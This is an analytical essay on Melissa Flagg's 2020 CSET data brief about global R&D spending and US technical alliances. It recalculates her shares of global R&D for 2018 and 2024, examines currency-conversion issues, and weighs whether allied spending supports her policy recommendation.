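# Melissa Flagg's CSET report "Global R&amp;D and a New Era of Alliances"

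## What the report says

*Global R&D and a New Era of Alliances* is a five-page data brief by Melissa Flagg on how research and development (R&D) is divided among countries and how the United States should respond. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, published it in June 2020. Flagg reports that the US share of global R&D had dropped below 28 percent by 2018, but that the United States and six other countries together still accounted for more than half. She therefore concludes that the United States should compete through alliances instead of alone.

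### Author, publisher and the debate of 2020

CSET was then little more than a year old, having opened in early 2019 within Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. It says it aims to give policymakers analysis of new technologies and their consequences for security. Most of its money came from Open Philanthropy. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy's page on the founding grant, lists the amount as $55 million over five years and describes the centre's initial focus as security and artificial intelligence. Flagg's brief is broader, covering R&D of every kind without singling out AI.

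Flagg had managed American defence research and spent most of a decade following other countries' science for the US government before she wrote that Washington was paying too little attention to that science. According to her official Department of Defense biography, *Melissa L. Flagg*, she became Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research in October 2015. She was responsible for policy and oversight of the department's science and technology programmes, from basic research to advanced technology development, and also oversaw its laboratories. Earlier she had directed the department's Office of Technical Intelligence, and from 2001 to 2009 she worked at the Office of Naval Research and the State Department on tracking technology around the world and on scientific cooperation with other countries. She also worked at the Army Research Laboratory and has a doctorate in pharmaceutical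 chemistry, according to CSET's *Melissa Flagg*.

In the first half of 2020, Washington was paying attention to China. In January, Diane Souvaine testified at a House science committee hearing called "Losing Ground". She chaired the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation and publishes the main official statistics on American science. Souvaine (2020), in *Losing Ground*, told the committee that US R&D had grown by an average of 4.3 percent a year since 2000, but that the US share of the world total had fallen from 37 to 25 percent. China had supplied almost a third of the world's growth and might already have overtaken the United States in 2019. The National Institutes of Health reported the board's findings in a newsletter item, Fogarty International Center's *China overtaking US as global research leader* (2020).

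Congress took up the theme in May. Schumer, Young and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. needs bipartisan push for scientific research after coronavirus*, an op-ed by two senators and two representatives, warned that China would invest more than the United States within ten years unless the country changed course. A week later the two senators introduced the bill that the op-ed had promised. Its opening findings, in the Congressional Record's *Endless Frontier Act* (2020), describe a race in key technologies whose winner "will be the superpower of the future". (The forecasts of when China would pull ahead turned out too early in one case and too late in the other. Agarwal (2026), in *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing*, relays the finding that China passed the United States in 2024.)

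Flagg opens by saying that the "prevailing narrative on great power competition gets only half the story right". This criticism fits the op-ed reasonably well but fits Souvaine less well, since she told the committee that China was "not the only story" and described a world with many scientific powers that both compete and depend on one another. The senators' bill also took other countries into account, with a clause that would have let research consortia that won its grants include members from treaty allies and security partners. Flagg's contribution was to add up what a particular group of countries spends, compare the total with China's, and base a strategy on the comparison.

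### The measures

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that collects economic statistics, defines R&D as systematic creative work that adds to the stock of knowledge or finds new applications for it. The usual national total is gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD), which covers all R&D spending by companies, research institutes, universities and government laboratories within a country in a year, including buildings, equipment and running costs. OECD's *Gross domestic spending on R&D* explains that GERD includes research in the country that foreigners pay for and excludes research abroad that residents pay for. Spending at a German carmaker's laboratory in Michigan, for example, counts toward American GERD. Flagg's figures for a country's "R&D investment" therefore measure spending on research done there, whoever pays for it.

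Flagg uses R&D totals and shares of global R&D throughout and gives no figures for R&D intensity. A country's share is its GERD divided by the total for all the countries counted, so counting more countries makes every share smaller. R&D intensity is GERD as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), and it can rank countries quite differently. In 2017, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2020* (2020), South Korea spent 4.6 percent of its GDP on R&D but accounted for only about 4 percent of the world total, while the United States accounted for a quarter of the total and ranked tenth in intensity.

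Statisticians have to convert spending in dollars, won and rupees to a single currency before adding it up, and the choice of conversion rate matters a good deal. OECD's *Purchasing power parities (PPP)* defines PPPs as rates that even out differences in price levels between countries. Suppose country A spends $150 billion on R&D and country B spends 1,000 billion crowns. At the market rate of ten crowns to the dollar, B spends $100 billion, less than A. But a basket of goods that costs $100 in A costs 500 crowns in B, so the PPP rate is five crowns to the dollar. At that rate, B spends $200 billion, more than A, although neither country's research has changed.

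China is a real example of country B. The National Science Board's *Comparing International R&D Expenditures* (2018) illustrates the problem with China's 2013 R&D, which came to $334 billion at PPP but only $191 billion at market rates. PPP is the international standard for comparing countries' R&D, and Flagg uses it too. A known weakness is that its basket represents the whole economy, while Chinese and Indian research tends to cluster in expensive cities, where a laboratory may cost far more to run than national prices suggest.

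### The figures

Global R&D spending rose from between $676 billion and $722 billion in 2000 to between $2.0 trillion and $2.2 trillion by 2018, which Flagg describes as more than tripling. She gives ranges because her sources disagree. US spending roughly doubled over the same years, from $269 billion to between $540 billion and $581 billion, and industry drove most of the increase.

The US share fell to about two-thirds of its earlier level because US spending roughly doubled while the world's roughly tripled. The earlier US total of $269 billion was about 40 percent of the world's $676 billion, while the 2018 total of $581 billion was a little under 28 percent of $2.1 trillion. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Research and Development Expenditures* (2020), the fact sheet from which Flagg took many of her numbers, states explicitly that the United States lost share without cutting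 its research.

The first of the brief's two figures compares the US share of global R&D in 2018 with its share in 1960, which was about 69 percent according to the fact sheet. In the text, Flagg says only that the United States dominated global R&D during the Cold War. The choice of 1960 makes the contrast dramatic. It also helps her case, though she does not spell this out, because most of the decline happened before China was a large spender, as other countries built up their own research. By 2000 the US share had already fallen to about 40 percent, while China's was still below 5 percent.

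Flagg then writes that, although the contest between the United States and China is a popular framework, the two countries together "make up only about half of global R&D spending". The fact sheet's 2018 figures put their combined share somewhat higher, at nearly 54 percent (27.6 and 26.3 percent). Still, looking at these two countries alone leaves out close to half of the world's research, and the rest of the brief depends on that observation.

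Flagg identifies Japan, Germany, South Korea, India, France and the United Kingdom as partners. She reports that these six countries and the United States together account for more than 50 percent of global R&D. China accounts for approximately 26 percent, and Russia, her example of another competitor, for 2 percent. The second figure shows spending by each of the seven countries, using 2018 OECD data except for India, for which she had to use a 2016 number from a trade magazine's forecast.

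This allied majority is the brief's main finding, and Flagg describes the countries in it in three ways. In the opening summary, the majority belongs to "the United States and its allies". In the body, she calls the six "like-minded nations with a true commitment to R&D funding", and in the caption to the second figure she calls them "potential technical partner nations". The last description is the most modest and the most accurate. India has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States, and none of the six had agreed to pool anything based on these figures.

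Flagg gives no test for like-mindedness or true commitment, and she does not explain why she chose only six countries. These six, the United States and China were the eight largest performers of R&D in 2017, according to the National Science Board, so size alone would have given her the same list apart from China. If like-mindedness affected her selection, its only effect was to exclude China.

### The recommendations

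The second half of the brief, headed "Takeaways", contains no numbers. Flagg argues that because R&D is now everywhere, "no nation will enjoy complete global technological dominance", and that international alliances are therefore "the surest path" for the United States. She wants these alliances to rest on new relationships, new approaches to securing supply chains and attracting talent, and a willingness to work as a team. She also argues that the United States should neither let its adversaries set the rules nor try to compete on their terms.

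She also insists that the new alliances cannot rest on the post-Cold War order and that the country should "shake off the constraints of Cold War models". She does not say which features of those models she means, but her interview with the news site Axios, which CSET's *Allies could shift U.S.-China scientific balance of power* reproduces in part, gives some of the answer. There she said that formal scientific alliances had historically grown out of larger political ones, and that governments had taken them for granted. She wanted politicians to stop treating technology as a side issue in diplomacy.

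Flagg calls the alternative a "technical alliance" but doesn't define the term in the brief. Judging by what she lists, it means countries cooperating on research, talent, supply chains and the setting of rules and standards, whether or not they have a defence treaty. Her longer CSET essay, *America's future lies in technical alliances*, supports this reading.

The brief is slight, probably by design, and its argument runs to fewer than 600 words. Its five endnotes cite four sources: the Congressional Research Service fact sheet, the National Science Board's report, the trade magazine's forecast and an OECD database that Flagg consulted on 20 May 2020. She collected no new data. She names no programme, budget or institution, and doesn't say which officials should act or by when. By contrast, the Endless Frontier Act, from the same spring, proposed a new technology directorate and listed ten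 fields for it to work on.

The totals, the shares and the allied majority in the first half of the brief all concern 2018 or earlier, and a reader can check them against published statistics. The second half includes forecasts. The forecast that no country will dominate technology completely is fairly safe when the largest spender has less than 28 percent of the total. Flagg makes a much bolder forecast when she writes that American values of openness and respect for human dignity, along with the military's ability to use the best R&D, "will survive only if we embrace alliances". The spending figures have no bearing on whether those values survive, and she cites no other evidence for the claim.

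Flagg's central recommendation is to work through alliances, which she considers the surest path. The only alternative she describes is going it alone, which she likens to a lone runner racing a marathon against the world. She does not compare alliances with a large increase in federal research spending at home, which Schumer and Young had asked Congress for a few weeks before.

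## How the spending figures were calculated and what they show now

Flagg's figures come mainly from an April 2020 fact sheet by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does policy research for Congress. CRS used the OECD's 2018 figures, in PPP dollars, to add up R&D spending by the OECD's members plus Argentina, China, Romania, Russia, Singapore, South Africa and Taiwan. The total was $2,107 billion, and the US share was 27.6 percent, which Flagg reports as "less than 28 percent".

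The CRS fact sheet gives the world total as $2.0 trillion in the opening paragraph and as $2.107 trillion a page later. The low end of Flagg's range for 2018 ($2.0 to $2.2 trillion) seems to be the first figure, although that figure doesn't fit the US share of 27.6 percent. With a total of $2.0 trillion, the share would have been 29 percent. The high end is close to the $2.190 trillion in R&D Magazine's *2018 Global R&D Funding Forecast Snapshot* (2018). The magazine's editors covered more than 115 countries, but they modelled each country's R&D largely from its GDP and published their forecast early in 2018, before most of that year's research had taken place.

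CRS said that the countries it left out were "likely to be small in relative terms". That is true of most of them, but not of India or Brazil. India's Department of Science and Technology estimated Indian spending at $68.8 billion for 2018–19, more than CRS's figure for France. Brazil spent between $34 billion and $42 billion in 2017, as did Russia, Taiwan and Italy, according to *Cross-National Comparisons of R&D Performance* from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which compiles the National Science Board's figures. Adding India and Brazil brings the total to about $2.21 trillion and lowers the US share to about 26 percent.

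### The 1960 figure

CRS derived the 69 percent for 1960 from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The global context for U.S. technology policy* (1997), not from the OECD data. Flagg's first figure therefore compares numbers from two sources, which may not cover the same countries or convert currencies in the same way.

The Commerce figures and the OECD data that CRS used may not match. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, summarised the Commerce document when it came out. According to that summary, the United States performed 70 percent of the world's R&D in 1950, but by 1994 the rest of the world was performing twice as much as the United States, which puts the US share at about a third. In the OECD data, the US share was 39.8 percent in 2000. It seems much likelier that the two series measure different things than that the US share rose more than six points in six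 years, in the middle of a long decline.

Sargent and Gallo (2021), in another CRS report, *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, repeat the 69 percent figure and add that American defence research alone made up 36 percent of the world total in 1960. They rely on the same Commerce document, and Sargent also wrote the fact sheet, so their report is not an independent check. The American share clearly fell, probably from roughly two-thirds to roughly a quarter, but "69 to 28" is more precise than the evidence supports.

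### Rebuilding the allied majority

The allied majority is easier to check, because every number except India's is in the fact sheet. In billions of dollars, the United States spent 581.6, Japan 171.3, Germany 141.4, South Korea 98.5, France 68.4 and the United Kingdom 53.1. These add up to 1,114.3, or 52.9 percent of the 2,107 total, so the United States and these five partners had a majority without India.

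India takes a little more care. Because CRS's total leaves it out, its spending has to go into both the allied sum and the world total. If India spent *x* billion dollars, the allied share is

(1,114.3 + *x*) / (2,107 + *x*).

Adding the Indian government's estimate of 68.8 to both the allied and world totals gives 1,183.1 out of 2,175.8, or 54.4 percent. Adding it only to the allied total would give 56.2 percent, which is too high because the world total would leave out Indian research.

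Flagg's number for India, the 2016 figure from R&D Magazine, may have been higher, because trade forecasts then were well above official figures. Instrument Business Outlook, a trade newsletter, reported that Indian R&D would grow by 8.3 percent to $83.27 billion in 2018, which implies about $77 billion for 2017, while the government's figure for 2017–18 was $63.2 billion. The difference has little effect on the allied share, which is between 54.2 and 54.7 percent for any value of *x* from 60 to 83. Adding Brazil to the total as well lowers the share to about 53 percent. Flagg's "more than 50 percent" was correct for 2018 on any reasonable reading of the PPP data.

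### Who took the American share?

Flagg argues that a narrow focus on China misses how much "the rest of the world has doubled down on R&D". The fact sheet's shares for 2000 and 2018 can be used to test this.

Over those years the US share fell by 12.2 points, from 39.8 to 27.6 percent, while China's rose by 21.4 points, from 4.9 to 26.3 percent. The rest of the world's combined share fell by 9.2 points, from 55.3 to 46.1 percent. Japan's dropped from 14.6 to 8.1 percent, and Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy also lost share. South Korea, Taiwan and Russia gained, but not by enough to offset those losses. China's gain in share therefore came from US partners as well as from the United States.

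This is a bit unfair to Flagg, because a country can spend much more and still lose share if China is growing faster. Spending outside the United States and China did grow faster than US spending. It rose from about $374 billion in 2000 to $971 billion in 2018, or 2.6 times as much, while US spending grew 2.2 times. (None of these figures is adjusted for inflation.) With China excluded from the totals, the US share falls from about 42 percent to about 37 percent, a drop of 4.4 points instead of 12.2, so roughly a third of the decline would have happened without China.

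Most of the decline happened before 2000 and had little to do with China. Flagg's explanation therefore fits the twentieth century well, but it fits the later years, which worried Washington in 2020, rather poorly. Her comparison of 1960 with 2018 does not separate the two periods.

The point is clearer in more recent data. In NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), the US share fell only from 31.2 percent in 2010 to 29.0 percent in 2024, while China's rose from 16.2 to 29.6 percent. The European Union lost 3.4 percentage points over those years and Japan lost 4.0, both more than the United States. Most of China's gain since 2010 has been matched by losses among countries that Flagg would want as partners or that resemble them.

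The allied majority has also been shrinking for a long time. In 2000, the United States and Japan alone accounted for 54 percent of global R&D spending. By 2018, their share had fallen below 36 percent, and adding four more countries brought it only to 53 percent.

### The same sum for 2024

The same calculation can be repeated for 2024 with figures from NCSES. The table compares them with the 2018 figures from CRS, in billions of current PPP dollars, and excludes India.

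| | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 581.6 | 1,009 |
| Japan | 171.3 | 234 |
| Germany | 141.4 | 193 |
| South Korea | 98.5 | 162 |
| France | 68.4 | 93 |
| United Kingdom | 53.1 | 115 (2023) |
| Sum of the six | 1,114.3 | 1,806 |
| Total for all countries counted | 2,107 | 3,480 |
| Share of the total | 52.9% | 51.9% |

By this count, the United States and its five partners still account for more than half of global R&D spending. The partners' combined share fell from 25.3 to 22.9 percent, but the US share rose from 27.6 to 29.0 percent, offsetting more than half of that decline. The United States now supplies 56 percent of the group's spending, up from 52 percent in 2018.

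NCSES reached $3,480 billion by adding up the OECD's members and "select non-OECD economies", much as CRS had done, so the figure is not really a world total. India again appears to be missing. The OECD has a wider estimate of $3.8 trillion, which includes close to $0.4 trillion for non-members other than China, such as Brazil and India. The six countries' $1,806 billion is only 47.5 percent of the OECD estimate. India would have to add at least $94 billion for a majority.

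In *Research & Development Statistics at a Glance 2025-26* (2026), India's Department of Science and Technology puts the country's R&D spending at $120.6 billion for 2023–24, up from $57.9 billion in 2020–21. With that figure, the allied total is $1,926.6 billion, just over half (50.7 percent) of $3.8 trillion.

The $3.8 trillion total is a rounded estimate, and the rounded parts the OECD lists add up to about $3.7 trillion. If the true total were between $3.75 trillion and $3.85 trillion, the allied share would be between 50.0 and 51.4 percent.

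The $3.8 trillion world total probably includes an older, smaller figure for India, because the OECD published its estimate in March 2026 and the Indian government published its new figure in July. If the older figure was near the $57.9 billion of 2020–21, using the new one raises the world total to about $3.86 trillion, and the allied share drops to 49.9 percent. The United States and the six partners now account for about half of global R&D, but whether their share is above or below half is unknown.

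### Figures that grew on paper

Two of the numbers in this calculation have jumped, which is unusual for research spending. The British figure more than doubled, from $53.1 billion in 2018 to $115 billion in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's September 2022 fact sheet update still listed British spending at $56.0 billion, using 2019 data. British R&D intensity also jumped, from 1.70 percent of GDP in 2015, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018), to 2.75 percent in 2023.

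British laboratories are unlikely to have doubled their work in five years, and a change in how statisticians count it is the likelier explanation. Recent growth has been modest. The National Centre for Universities and Business (NCUB) reports real increases of 0.7 percent in 2023 and 2.6 percent in 2024, with intensity steady at about 2.7 percent for three years. (NCSES had no 2024 figure for the United Kingdom. Growth of 2.6 percent would add about $3 billion before inflation, too little to matter.)

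The jump in the British figures hides part of the partners' decline. The combined share of the other four partners in the table fell from 22.8 percent of the total in 2018 to 19.6 percent in 2024, a steeper drop than for all five. If the newer British series is more accurate, the allied majority in 2018 was somewhat larger than Flagg could have known.

India's series has a similar break. In the department's *S&T Indicators Tables* (2026), spending in rupees rises by 53 percent between 2020–21 and 2021–22, after a small fall the year before, and spending on R&D in higher education more than doubles. The jump comes just where the latest national survey appears to replace the previous one. The latest survey used company reports and other outside records to fill gaps. Some of the growth is surely real, since 2020–21 was a pandemic year and spending kept rising afterwards, but much of the jump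 seems to come from better counting. Without it, India would probably have fallen short of the $94 billion.

Even the comparison between the United States and China varies with the source and year. China's R&D spending was 95 percent of the American figure in CRS's table for 2018 and 81 percent in its table for 2020. It was 96 percent for 2023, according to an OECD figure cited in Worlddidac's *Global R&D Transitions*, and 102 percent for 2024. The most likely explanation for the apparent drop in 2020 is a revised conversion rate. China's spending grew by only 5 percent in the two years between CRS's tables, but its average growth since 2004 was more than 14 percent a year, according to Hourihan's *It's Official*, an article for the Association of American Universities.

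This also affects Flagg's headline. The US share was 27.6 percent for 2018 in the 2020 fact sheet, but 30.7 percent for 2020 in the 2022 update. Comparisons between years are more reliable when the figures come from the same edition of the data. The table above takes its 2018 column from the 2020 edition and its 2024 column from the 2026 edition, so differences of a point or two between the columns mean little.

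### China passes the United States

China spent $1,028 billion on R&D in 2024 and the United States $1,009 billion. NCSES's *Executive Summary* says only that China "is estimated to have surpassed" the United States for the first time. Together they accounted for about 59 percent of NCSES's total, or about 54 percent of the OECD's wider one. Flagg's remark that the two countries make up "only about half" is therefore slightly out of date, but still roughly right.

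China's lead of $19 billion is less than 2 percent and is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. NCSES's national total for the United States in 2024 is $993 billion, and the $1,009 billion figure is adjusted for international comparison. That adjustment adds $16 billion, which is nearly as large as China's lead.

The choice of conversion rate matters far more. The OECD warns that the available purchasing power parities (PPPs) "are designed for GDP and not R&D" and that later benchmarking may change them significantly. American statisticians raised a similar problem years ago in *International R&D Comparisons*, which cites the lack of R&D-specific exchange rates as a reason for caution about China's absolute totals.

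The OECD's own figures show how much the comparison depends on the conversion rate. The latest PPP rate is about 3.5 yuan to the dollar, which puts China's spending at 102 percent of the American level in 2024. At 4 yuan, the rate for the 2020 benchmark year, China is at between 90 and 95 percent, still behind the United States. At market exchange rates, it spent about half as much as the United States. (The OECD gives the market rate as 6 yuan, but its figure of one half implies about 7.) Market rates understate Chinese research because similarly skilled researchers earn less in dollars in China, so the true ratio is probably between a half and one. The trend is clearer than the level. Even at market rates, China's spending rose from 8 percent of the American total in 2004 to 44 percent in 2014 and about 50 percent in 2024, so most of its catching up on that measure happened between 2004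 and 2014.

Flagg's use of PPP weakens her own claim. At market rates, China's spending roughly halves, while the European Union's falls from 60 to 43 percent of the American level. If every other country in NCSES's total shrank in the same proportion as the European Union, the United States and the five partners without India would have about 62 percent of the total instead of 51.9 percent. This estimate is rough because the yen, the won and the pound each differ from the euro, but the allies would have a comfortable majority at market rates, whereas their majority is in doubt at PPP.

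The OECD had planned to release revised estimates on 30 September 2026. The later version of its announcement, OECD (2026), omits that date and gives 31 March 2027 for the next update and the first official figures for 2025.

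## Does shared spending make the case for alliances?

In the brief, Flagg goes from the allied majority to her recommendation in a single step. But the majority only describes how much seven countries spent, and a good deal more has to be true before it can tell the United States what to do. Her argument needs at least four further premises:

1. R&D spending is a fair indicator of technological capacity.
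2. The partners want the same ends as the United States.
3. Governments can combine the partners' capacity.
4. An alliance would combine it better than existing trade and scientific contact do.

These premises matter more than the exact size of the majority, because a group gains no special advantage by passing 50 percent of the world's R&D. A group with 45 percent that satisfied all four premises would be more useful than a group with 60 percent whose members could not work together.

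### The fuller case

Flagg's longer essay, *America's Future Lies in Technical Alliances*, covers some of what the brief leaves out. CSET's copy gives no date or earlier place of publication, but she reuses whole phrases from the brief, along with spending data for 2018, so she probably wrote the essay in 2020 as well.

Flagg describes an alliance as countries "joining together in activities that leverage R&D" so that global norms continue to support open societies. A treaty is optional. Partners would make it easier for technical workers to move among them and would protect their supply chains. She doesn't say which aim should come first, and she leaves open whether alliances will form around particular supply chains, common workforce needs, infrastructure or standards.

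Flagg does give numbers for talent. American universities awarded more than 45,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2015, up from 28,000 in 2000. More than 30,000 of the 2015 graduates were US citizens, and two-thirds of the other 15,000 or so came from "high-tech, value-aligned nations". Flagg does not list those nations, though India is presumably one of them. In *System Re-engineering*, a CSET brief from September 2020, Flagg and Harris add that people from overseas make up roughly 60 percent of the computer scientists and engineers with doctorates in the US workforce. The largest groups come from India and China, so one of the main sources of this talent is also the main US competitor.

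The essay also calls for alliances at home. By Flagg's count, the federal government pays for only about a quarter of American R&D, and companies, philanthropists, universities and states pay for the rest. She suggests consortia in which the government "sometimes leads, sometimes follows and sometimes simply watches".

### Spending as a measure of capacity

Flagg recognizes that spending measures effort, not results. She and Harris call dollars the easiest proxy for the size and health of a research system, but they add that success is "about much more than money".

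The seven allied countries did not publish most of the world's science and engineering articles, even if they accounted for most of its R&D spending. In 2018, the United States, Japan, Germany, India and the United Kingdom together published about 35 percent of these articles, according to NCSES. To bring the seven countries up to half, France and South Korea would have had to publish more than a third of the articles from outside those five countries and China, which isn't plausible. By 2024, the five countries' share had fallen to 28.5 percent, while China alone had 30.6 percent.

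Papers are a flawed measure too. They miss most of what companies develop, and NCSES warns that paper mills, which sell authorship of fraudulent articles, distort the counts. Flagg nevertheless examined publications in a later briefing paper, *Research security, collaboration, and the changing map of global R&D*. According to CSET's summary, the European Union had become more prominent over 20 years in fields such as condensed-matter physics and psychiatry. This supports her view that looking only at the United States and China misses a lot, but it does not restore the majority.

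A single year's spending also leaves out what countries learned in earlier years. Counting that knowledge would strengthen Flagg's case for alliances. The allies' share of spending was higher in earlier decades, so they probably hold a larger share of the accumulated knowledge than their share of 2018 spending suggests.

A more serious problem is that spending totals do not show who controls technology that others cannot easily replace. Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy or Liability?*, an audit of seven US allies for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, give examples from the chip industry. Japan accounted for about 8 percent of global R&D in 2018, but its companies make 53 percent of the world's silicon wafers and 88 percent of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop the pattern. The Netherlands, which is not one of Flagg's six partners,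 is home to the company that builds lithography machines using German lasers and lenses.

The Carnegie audit comes closest to testing what individual partners could contribute. Chivvis and colleagues read the strategies of the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations and identified eight things Washington wants from allies in its competition with China. They then rated each ally as very, somewhat or not important to each goal, estimated how likely it was to help, and considered the risk that it would drag the United States into a war. They describe the ratings as subjective. The seven allies they rated include all of Flagg's partners except India, as well as Australia and the Philippines.

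The table shows the technology ratings for the four audited allies that spent the most on R&D in 2018. Each entry gives the ally's importance, then its likelihood of helping.

| | R&D in 2018 ($ billion) | Chip supply chains | Keeping advanced technology from China | Restricting investment in Chinese technology | Developing weapons with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 171.3 | Very; very likely | Very; somewhat likely | Very; somewhat likely | Somewhat; very likely |
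| Germany | 141.4 | Very; somewhat likely | Somewhat; somewhat likely | Very; somewhat unlikely | Somewhat; very likely |
| South Korea | 98.5 | Very; very likely | Very; somewhat likely | Very; somewhat likely | Somewhat; very likely |
| France | 68.4 | Not important | Somewhat; somewhat unlikely | Very; somewhat unlikely | Not important |

An ally's spending is only loosely related to its importance. South Korea spent much less than Germany but rates at least as high in every column. The United Kingdom spent less than any of the four, yet Chivvis and colleagues consider it the most important ally for developing weapons. Although France has a strong arms industry, it rates as unimportant in that area because it prefers to keep full control of its designs. French military research adds to Flagg's total, but the United States gets little use from it.

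(A high rating is not always a compliment. France and Germany are "very important" for restricting investment because their companies invest so much in China.)

### What the partners want

The likelihood ratings are lower where helping would reduce an ally's business in China. Japan and South Korea are rated very likely to help build chip supply chains, which brings them factories and subsidies, but only somewhat likely to help keep technology from China. Japan restricted exports of 23 chipmaking technologies in 2023 under American pressure, but China's share of Japan's chipmaking equipment exports still rose from 39 to 47 percent during the 2024 fiscal year. The German equipment maker SÜSS MicroTec cut back on American suppliers so that US export controls would not apply to it.

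Flagg's phrase "like-minded" obscures the difference between supporting open societies and agreeing on how much trade with China to give up. Japan and Germany can disagree with other countries about that trade without being any less democratic.

Flagg has a good reply, because she never asked for a complete break with China. She and Harris write that forcing one would probably backfire, and they doubt that all US allies would cut their research ties. An alliance whose members only agree on standards and do some research together needs much less common purpose than one meant to hold China back. Chivvis and colleagues judge allies against Washington's strategy, so their ratings probably understate support for Flagg's milder kind of alliance, though it would also do less to limit China's progress.

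India is the hardest case. Chivvis and colleagues leave it out because the United States has no treaty commitment to defend it, although they say it could bring a range of benefits. Flagg's wider definition of an alliance does not require such a treaty, but it does not show that India shares American aims. Wadhwa (2023), in an opinion piece for *Fortune*, argues that India is more likely to join a scientific effort to uplift humanity than a political or military alliance. That is a reason to invite India, but the projects he has in mind concern cancer, poverty and pandemics, so an alliance designed to attract India might have little to do with competing against China. Even without India, the countries on Flagg's list would still account for a majority of global R&D spending.

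The partners also have to want to work with the United States, which has become less certain since 2020. Chivvis and colleagues say the Trump administration's broad tariffs appear to have eroded trust, and warn that allied leaders will stop supporting American goals if Washington keeps undermining that trust. They cite polls in which the share of German voters who considered the United States a trustworthy partner fell from 54 percent in October 2024 to 16 percent in March 2025. After the April 2025 tariffs, 77 percent of respondents in Japan doubted that the United States would defend them in a crisis, compared with fewer than 60 percent in earlier surveys. The Belfer Center (2025) reports that American pressure has led many close partners to consider turning elsewhere.

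Governments often keep cooperating with a country even when polls show that their voters distrust it. South Korea agreed to invest $350 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal, so pressure can bring in investment even if it also causes resentment. But Flagg's argument depends on willing partners, and a government that invests to settle a trade dispute may not want to share its best research.

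### Whose research is it?

Governments do not own most of the research in Flagg's total. Business paid for 75 percent of US R&D in 2024 and carried out 77 percent, according to NCSES. Across the OECD, business carries out 73 percent. The US federal government paid for 19 percent of American R&D, or about $190 billion, between 5 and 6 percent of the world total. Washington can offer its partners a say in how it spends that money, about half of which goes to defence, but it cannot offer them the laboratories of companies such as Apple and Pfizer.

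Many of these companies also compete with one another across borders. Toyota, Volkswagen and General Motors all add to the allied total, but each does research partly to take customers from the other two.

Countries also specialise in different industries. Motor vehicles account for 34 percent of business R&D in Germany and 28 percent in Japan, but only 5 percent in the United States. Electronics, including chips, makes up about half of South Korea's. American companies lean towards software and information services (30 percent) and pharmaceuticals (17 percent). These differences can make partners more or less useful to one another, depending on how their work fits together.

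Suppose Germany and Japan each spend $10 billion on R&D. If German engineers develop a laser for printing chips while Japanese chemists develop the coating it exposes, each result makes the other more valuable, and $20 billion is a reasonable measure of the joint effort. If a German and a Japanese carmaker each spend $10 billion on similar batteries, the total is still $20 billion, but the two countries may end up with little more than one good battery design.

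Duplication can be useful. Two teams may succeed where one would fail, and a country that fears losing its source of chips wants a second one. Chinese companies presumably duplicate one another's work too. But total spending doesn't show how much overlap is useful and how much is waste, and Flagg and Harris accept this when they call for analysis of whether partnerships are "overlapping, complementary, or competitive".

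Comparing R&D spending one field at a time would be a good start. China spent more than any other country on business R&D in electronics, $117 billion in 2022, while American companies spent about $111 billion in 2023. South Korean and Japanese research would make a large difference in that field, while German research on cars would make very little, although it counts just as much towards Flagg's majority.

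Flagg's best reply to the ownership problem is that governments don't need to pool anyone's budget. They decide who gets a visa, which exports need a licence and which standards they recognise, and companies respond to all three. I find this the most convincing version of her proposal, but it weakens the link to the spending figures, because an alliance would influence the research counted in her total but not control it.

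### How many partners?

Flagg's longer essay also gives totals for larger groups. The seven countries account for more than 52 percent of global R&D, 14 countries for more than 60 percent, and 20 for two-thirds. By her figures, the United States alone accounts for about 25 percent, so the first six partners add an average of roughly 4.5 points each and the next 13 only about 1.1.

Agreement gets harder as the group grows. If each government independently had a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposed rule, all seven would accept it 48 percent of the time, all 14 would accept it 23 percent of the time, and all 20 would accept it only 12 percent of the time. These odds are only an illustration, because real governments influence one another, but a group of 20 that required unanimity would find agreement much harder in exchange for roughly 14 extra percentage points of global R&D spending.

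The largest group also stretches the idea of like-mindedness, because it covers nearly all the research done outside the countries Flagg worries about. By her count, China and other countries of concern, such as Russia and Iran, have 27 percent of global R&D. The group of 20 has two-thirds, which leaves only about 6 percent for everyone else.

Chivvis and colleagues similarly argue that the more resilient any alliance network becomes, the less any one ally matters. A small country such as the Netherlands can still be worth including for something that only it makes. Flagg and Harris reject a "one-size-fits-all approach" and favour focused partnerships, which would let a few countries work on chips and a different few on vaccines. That avoids most of the bargaining problem, but no single partnership's members would then account for 52 percent of the world's R&D, let alone two-thirds.

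### What an alliance would add

Companies and scientists already work across borders without a technical alliance. US companies' affiliates spent $43.1 billion on R&D in Europe in 2023, according to AmCham EU's *Transatlantic Economy 2026* (2026). That equals about 6 percent of what businesses spent on R&D inside the United States that year. European totals include this spending, so US companies already control some of the partner capacity that Flagg wants to reach.

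In *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding*, Miao, Larivière and colleagues (2023) traced the grants that researchers acknowledge in their papers. The share of papers with authors from more than one country rose from 14 percent in 2000 to nearly a third in 2020. Yet only about 10 percent of papers acknowledge funding from more than one country, and that share has barely changed.

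A sceptic could conclude that scientists manage well without joint funding, but Flagg could answer that governments are missing an opportunity, especially in Asia. Only 11 percent of Indian papers, 14 percent of South Korean papers and 17 percent of Japanese papers acknowledge any foreign funding, compared with an average of 41 percent in EU countries. Half of her six partners are therefore among the countries where joint programmes would make the most difference. The low figures may also mean that these countries prefer to pay for their own science, and Miao and colleagues note that China and India are relatively reluctant to collaborate internationally.

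The United States would start from a strong position. Miao and colleagues estimate that ending US funding for research involving foreign scientists would have affected an average of 17.5 percent of each country's papers in 2018, up from about 12 percent in 2009. No other funder reached 10 percent. China funds more papers overall but has much less influence on research elsewhere.

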